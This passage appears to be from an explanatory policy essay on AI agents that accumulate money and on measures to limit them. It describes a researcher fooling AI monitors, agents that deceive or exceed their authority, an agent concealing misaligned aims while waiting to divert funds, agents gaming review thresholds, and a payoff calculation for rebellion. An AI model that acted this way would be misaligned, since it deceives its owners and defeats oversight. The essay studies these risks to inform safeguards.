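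These agents were told to make as much money as possible, so their conduct does not show that they had aims of their own. They used bad means to reach the goal they were given. An agent that pursued a hidden aim by honest methods would leave less evidence in its emails.

### Reading what agents write

One Vending-Bench run produces between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Few owners would read them all, but another AI model could. METR, a research group that tests advanced AI models, found in its *Progress Report* (2026) that monitoring models' written reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models relied on that reasoning for hard tasks. The monitoring systems AI companies already use caught many instances of harmful behavior.

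But monitors are not hard to get around. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. A human can plan in private more easily than a model that has to write out its reasoning.

FINRA has begun to warn brokers about AI agents. In its 2026 oversight report, it says that agents may act beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and that people may struggle to trace how an agent reached a decision after many steps. It also warns that badly designed rewards could lead agents to make decisions that harm investors, firms or markets. The agent in the first section, which learned to aim for a high balance, would fit that description.

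FINRA suggests that brokers using agents consider how to track the agents' actions, how to restrict them, and where a person should oversee them. These suggestions don't set new limits on what an agent may earn. They would help most with decisions that look wrong on review. They would help less with a sensible purchase of shares, which looks the same whether the agent is seeking profit for its owner or for itself.

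### When misbehavior costs the agent profit

An owner would have less need to detect wrong aims if the agent lost something by acting on them. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) studies when such losses would restrain an agent. He works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the views in the paper are his own.

In Pinter's model, a firm gives an AI agent computing capacity A. The agent uses an amount a for productive work and diverts the rest, b, to a task the owner did not authorize, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem behind it. It divides the capacity to maximize

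mΠ(a) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

Π is the firm's profit, and m is the fraction its owners can expect to keep. The second term is the agent's reward from the unauthorized task. The agent cares more about this task when ψ is larger, and b₀ determines how quickly the reward from further diversion declines. The agent therefore values both the profit and the diversion.

If it diverts anything, it continues until the profit it gives up on the next unit equals the extra reward:

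mΠₐ = ψ/(b₀ + b),

where Πₐ is the profit from one more unit of productive work. If ψ is small enough, the agent may divert nothing. It can have the wrong aims without acting on them, because acting on them would cost too much profit.

Prices add to this restraint. When agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, firms have less AI capacity for production to combine with human labor, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining AI work more profitable at the margin, so each agent would give up more profit by diverting another unit of capacity.

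The restraint weakens when diversion puts everyone's income at risk. Pinter assumes that total diversion across agents raises the chance of a common loss, for example because agents damage systems outside their own firms. The loss reduces business income but not the agent's reward from the unauthorized task. As the loss becomes more likely, m falls and productive work becomes less attractive to the agent. The agent then diverts more, which further raises the chance of a loss.

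In one of Pinter's numerical examples, the common loss destroys 99% of output and the same economy can settle at any of three levels of diversion. The last two columns follow from his formulas.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of the common loss | Share of profit owners can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

Agents divert little if they expect little diversion, but if they expect a lot, profit seems hardly worth earning and they divert most of their capacity. The middle outcome is unstable because a small change in expectations would push the economy towards one of the others. If ψ were about a fifth higher, only an outcome with high diversion would remain.

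Pinter chose these figures as illustrations of the mechanism, not as predictions. He also asked several leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. He treats this exercise as exploratory, and AI models are an odd source for estimates of how far such models would misbehave.

In the model, more checking by owners helps, but less than one might expect. If every firm spends more on verifying what its agents do, productive work increases and wages rise. Productive AI work then becomes less profitable, which restores some of the incentive to divert.

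All of this depends on the agent valuing its firm's profit. Pinter suggests it might, because the firm's revenue pays for its computing. An agent that cared only about the unauthorized task, and gained nothing from the firm's success, would have no reason to hold back.

### An agent that waits

In Pinter's basic model, the agent divides its capacity once, and whatever it diverts reduces profit immediately. An owner who knew what a well-behaved agent would earn could notice the shortfall. But an agent might work honestly for years to divert more money later. Until then there would be no shortfall, because the agent would want the profit as much as the owner did. Pinter also extends his model over many periods, but there households save and build up AI capacity, and the agents do not build up money for a later aim of their own.

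In the profit sweep example, an agent could gain more by waiting. If the agent, rather than the owner, took the profits from the $10 million account each year, it would have $30 million after ten years, including the original sum. If it instead left the profits to compound and took everything at the end, it would have $62 million.

Waiting also carries a risk, because the owner may withdraw the money or replace the agent. If the yearly return is R and the yearly chance of losing access is p, a dollar left in the account for another year is worth (1 + R)(1 − p) to the agent on average. Waiting pays as long as

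p < R/(1 + R).

At an annual return of 20%, waiting is worthwhile for the agent only if its chance of losing access is below 16.7% a year. At 50%, that limit rises to 33%. A more profitable agent therefore has more reason to wait, and its owner is also less likely to see a reason to replace it.

An agent might not wait. Companies often replace AI models within a year or two, so the chance of losing access may be well above these levels, though this matters less to an agent that expects its successor to share its aims. An agent that could secretly move money and earn the same return elsewhere would also have no reason to leave it with the owner. However, an agent that steals early might be exposed and lose everything it could have taken later.

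A good record lets the owner rule out only agents that would divert money at once. Suppose she starts out believing there is a 90% chance that the agent's aims are right, a 5% chance that it would divert money at once and a 5% chance that it would wait before doing so. A few years of full profits rule out immediate diversion, so the chance that the agent has the wrong aims falls from 10% to 5/95, or about 5.3%. More good years would not lower it further, because an honest agent and one that is still waiting would produce the same profits.

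METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority, but it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This does not rule out an agent with the wrong aims that is still earning money lawfully, because it would not have taken such actions yet. But an agent would need strategic judgment and stealth to conceal its aims for years while people or other models read its reasoning, and METR found that current agents were much weaker at both than at software engineering.

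## Should an agent's capital be capped outright?

An owner who can't tell an honest agent from one waiting to act dishonestly can still limit how much money it controls. A public authority could cap the capital of every agent in the same way, without needing to know the agents' goals. No country seems to have such a cap, and the law generally treats money managed by an AI agent as belonging to the agent's owner.

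A cap would be worth its cost only if accumulated money gave an agent real power, which is disputed.

### What money could buy

Money can already buy computing, data and ordinary labor, but talent is harder to buy. A rich employer may struggle to recognize the best people in a field she doesn't know. Such people are also rare, and many care more about their own projects than about pay. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more money behind it for much of its history, yet SpaceX far outgrew it.

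AI workers would remove most of these obstacles. A brilliant human researcher usually works for one employer, but anyone who can pay for the computing could run copies of a brilliant AI model. If AI systems come to do most paid work, money will buy more than it does now, and people without money will have less to bargain with because strikes, for example, work only while employers need the strikers.

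In the Bottleneck Labs test, running one agent for three days cost about $400, or about $49,000 a year. At that price, $10 million would keep about 200 agents running for a year, and $10 billion would keep about 200,000. The agents in that test earned nothing, so a large staff of them would not be worth much today. But an agent that saved its money could hire better ones later.

Wealth might also make an agent more capable. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a capability-wealth feedback loop in which capable agents earn more, spend it on computing and become more capable still. They cite evidence for only the first step, from one experiment in which more capable agents negotiated better deals with other agents. The later steps are less certain, because running more copies of a model is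 much cheaper than training a better one.

### Would a rich agent have more to lose?

Governments can tax, freeze or seize money that an agent holds openly. Arbel and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that A-corps, their proposed AI-run companies, would give resources to an agent that later turns against people. They argue that a capable agent with bad aims would gather resources anyway, but less visibly, whereas governments could legally confiscate an A-corp's assets and dissolve it.

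This works less well for cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels note that users can hide where their money came from by passing it through mixers, which combine many people's coins. As more sellers accept stablecoins directly, agents may also rely less on the exchanges where authorities can step in.

Wealth could also give an agent a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that, under present law, humans and AIs with conflicting goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other side did, although both would prefer peace to a damaging conflict. They propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. The two sides could then make many small trades that benefit both, and they would lose all future trades if they fought.

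*The case for AI property rights*, a blog post by Guive Assadi, adds that AIs with property would want property in general to be safe. An AI that helped seize human wealth would have to worry that other AIs might take its own next. It would also find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, he argues that a right to wages would also give companies a stronger commercial reason to align their AIs, because they would have to persuade an AI to hand over part of its pay to cover the cost of training and running it.

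Rights might even help with the agent that hides its aims and waits. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that a misaligned AI has a reason to pretend to be aligned if it expects people to shut it down or modify it when they find out. With legal protection, it could state its aims and bargain.

The weakness in the argument for peace is that wealth may also make rebellion more likely to succeed. Suppose an agent expects to gain V by staying within the law and T by overthrowing it, and that a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. If s is the chance of success, rebellion pays when

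sT > V.

Let T be 100, V be 10 and s be 5%. Rebellion is then worth 5 on average, so the agent does better by keeping the peace. Suppose the agent becomes richer, and the extra money raises V to 20 and s to 25%. Rebellion is then worth 25 on average, so the agent has a reason to attempt it.

AIs might also respect one another's property but not people's. Assadi's argument depends on each AI fearing that its own property could be taken next, and this fear would be weaker if the AIs had agreed to take only from humans. Human groups have often taken from much weaker groups while keeping the law among themselves.

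An agent can also leave people with less power without breaking the law. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the term "peaceful human disempowerment" for a future in which humanity loses much of its share of wealth and decision-making without violence. Arbel and colleagues reply that the gains from automation will go to somebody, quite possibly a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Their reply depends on voters still controlling their governments when most of the money belongs to someone else.

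Both sides of this debate assume that AIs would find money very useful, so wealth would probably give an agent some power. The argument for peace counts against a low cap on what AIs may own, since an agent at its cap gains nothing more from honest work. But the argument hardly applies to an agent that trades with its principal's money, because that agent owns nothing it could lose by rebelling.

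### What researchers have proposed

Several works propose or discuss limits on AI agents, but none of those below sets a maximum in dollars.

The closest proposal to an outright cap comes from Google DeepMind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents deal with each other in a separate market with monitored connections to the outside. No agent, group of agents or owner of agents should acquire outsized power and computing there. If one of them began to monopolize computing, the market could isolate it and impose strict quotas. The paper also lists taxes on excessive accumulation. These rules would apply only inside that market, so they would not affect an agent with an ordinary brokerage account.

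Reid and colleagues mention taxes and ceilings as possible remedies when a few agents capture a shared resource, but they don't recommend any policy. They expect such remedies to work best for things a platform tracks itself, such as reputation scores. Money is harder to tax or cap, because an agent could spread it over many banks and brokers.

Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could choose a licensing system in which an A-corp's permitted size depends on its record of trustworthiness. This system would also give a higher limit to an agent that was only waiting to misuse its money.

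Other proposals would limit a system's agency or spending, but not its wealth. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal ceilings on how much agency developers may build into a system, comparable to emission standards for cars. A simple trading program could stay below such a ceiling and still compound its profits for decades. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends digital wallets with spending caps, lists of approved recipients and human approval for large payments. The principal sets these controls, which restrict payments out of the wallet but not the balance that builds up in it.

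The following designs for a ceiling go further. They follow from the argument about growth, and their figures are only illustrations.

### A $10 million ceiling for each agent

The simplest design is a law against letting any one agent control more than $10 million. Banks and brokers could enforce it because they know how much is in each account, and financial regulators could check that they did. Any money above the limit would go to the principal. An agent that started with $1 million and earned 50% a year would reach the limit in just under six years. The limit would have to apply to the value of the agent's positions as well as its equity, or an agent with $10 million in equity and 2:1 leverage could control $20 million.

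Such a cap would not affect most small investors. But a pension fund that wanted AI to manage $50 billion would need 5,000 agents, or a person to approve the trades. If that person approved every trade without reviewing it, the fund would technically comply, but the agent would still control all the money.

An agent could also stay under the cap by spending. If it earned 20% on $10 million, it could use each year's $2 million to pay for computing in advance. After ten years the account would still hold $10 million, and the agent would have bought $20 million of computing. The law could count prepaid computing as an asset, but political influence or a network of people who owed the agent favors would be much harder to value. The law would therefore have to limit spending as well as wealth.

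Some principals would move their agents to a country without a cap. Tomašev and colleagues want international coordination to prevent such safe havens, but a country that attracted the agents' business would have a reason to stay out of any agreement.

### A thousand copies

A cap on each agent does not limit the total held by many copies of the same model. With a $10 million cap, 1,000 copies could control $10 billion. The law could instead apply one $10 million limit to all the copies together, but each copy would then be allowed very little, as the last column shows.

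| Copies of one model | Total if each may control $10 million | Average per copy if all share $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 100 | $1 billion | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| 150,000 | $1.5 trillion | $67 |

The last row is roughly the number of customers who had opened agent accounts at Robinhood by September. If they all used the same model, a shared limit of $10 million would make the accounts nearly useless. A limit of $10 billion would let each account hold about $67,000 on average, but one customer's account could still stop growing because other customers had used up the limit.

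A shared limit makes sense only if the copies might act together. Running on the same model doesn't let a thousand copies with a thousand owners combine their money, and each owner can still withdraw her own. But training may have given the copies the same unintended aim, and each might then spend its owner's money pursuing it.

It is also unclear what should count as a copy. Arbel and colleagues point out that one AI agent may consist of many instances running on several companies' models, and that identical instances may have different tasks and memories. A firm could also retrain a model slightly and claim it was new. Futures rules add up accounts by owner or controller, so they don't help with copies that belong to unrelated owners.

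Enforcing a cap would require information that no single company has. A broker knows how much an account holds, but not necessarily which model runs it. A developer that runs its model on its own servers knows who its customers are, but not what is in their brokerage accounts. A developer that has released its model for anyone to download may not even know who uses it.

The public registry that Arbel and colleagues propose for A-corps could collect some of this information. It could record that an agent may commit its company to no more than $10,000, and any larger transaction would fail an automatic check. They want the law to require agents to register and businesses to check the registration, because some businesses would prefer not to know whom they were dealing with.

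According to Reid and colleagues, however, AI agents currently have no widely trusted issuer of identities. They report that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals, or one for about every 88 agents. With $10 million each, 88 agents could control $880 million.

Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person at most one basic credential and linking all of her agents to it. A government could then cap the total capital held by each owner's agents, which would be much easier than counting copies of a model. This would stop one person from evading the cap by dividing her money among many agents, but it would not limit the combined capital of agents that share an aim but have different owners.

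Agents acting together may not always do more harm than agents acting separately. In one version of his model, Pinter lets a single AI controller direct the computing of many firms. The controller takes into account that diverting capacity lowers the wages its firms pay, which encourages diversion, and makes a common loss more likely, which discourages it. Bringing more firms under one controller can therefore increase or reduce diversion.

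### Reviews as an account grows

The law could require a review instead of a cap when an agent's account reached $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Brokers would report the accounts, and a regulator or licensed auditor would examine them. An honest owner would have to pay for the review and perhaps wait for the result, but her account could then keep growing. The imaginary agent that turned $1 million into $1 billion in seventeen years would face a review about every six years.

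Fast growth could also trigger a review, but it is a poor sign of skill or danger. If doubling within a year triggered a review, an agent that earned a steady 50% a year would never face one. Luck would also cause many false alarms. An account with no edge and a yearly volatility of 60%, which is plausible for one that trades cryptocurrency, has about a 7% chance of doubling in a year, so 150,000 such accounts would lead to about 11,000 reviews a year. Exempting accounts below $1 million would remove most of these reviews.

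An agent that knew the thresholds could stay just below them, for example by keeping its account at $9.9 million and spending the rest. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do this with any fixed threshold, so they recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret, as financial auditors do. Secret triggers would make planning harder for honest owners, though this matters less if crossing one leads only to a review.

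The reviewers could learn little about an agent's aims from its profits, so they would have to examine its payments and written reasoning, and the law would have to require owners to keep those records.

### A duty to pay out profits

The law could also make something like a profit sweep compulsory. American real estate investment trusts have to distribute at least 90% of their taxable income to keep their special tax treatment. If an agent earned 50% a year and had to pay out 90% of its profit, its account would grow by 5% a year and take about 14 years to double. A thousandfold increase would take over 140 years, compared with 17 if the agent kept all its profit.

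Brokers could make the payments automatically, and tax authorities could check them against the account's reported income. Honest owners would give up growth, as they do with a voluntary sweep.

The definition of profit would matter because taxable income generally leaves out gains on investments that the owner has not sold. If profit meant taxable income, an agent could avoid payouts by holding on to investments that had risen in value. Counting those gains would force it to sell some investments to raise cash. The owner could also return each payout to the agent the next day unless the law restricted new deposits.

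Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp could let its AI manager use some of the company's assets for the manager's own aims, as a kind of salary. A payout rule would have to limit these salaries, or the agent could build up capital from them.

A requirement to pay out profits would be easiest to enforce where an owner can already withdraw the money, but it would be of little use if only the agent holds the key to its wallet.

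### Limits on computing

An agent with its own wallet still needs computers to run on. Reid and colleagues suggest containing agents that copy themselves without permission by limiting their computing resources, number of copies and total spending. Data center operators could enforce some of these limits without knowing how much money an agent had. But each operator would see only the computing that an agent bought from it, so the agent could get around the limits by spreading its purchases over several operators.

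Pinter's model suggests that broad limits on computing could sometimes backfire, but in his one-sector economy a small coordinated cut in AI capacity can make people better off. Investors may install too much capacity because they ignore how their own adds to the common risk and weakens the price pressure on agents to do useful work.

The result can change when there are two sectors, which in his example make software and consumer devices. Adding AI capacity to the device sector increases both device output and diversion there. But software becomes relatively scarce, its price rises, and the agents that make it return to useful work. Total diversion falls and people are better off. A small charge on AI capacity therefore helps in one sector and does harm in the other, and a regulator would have to know which is which before setting it.
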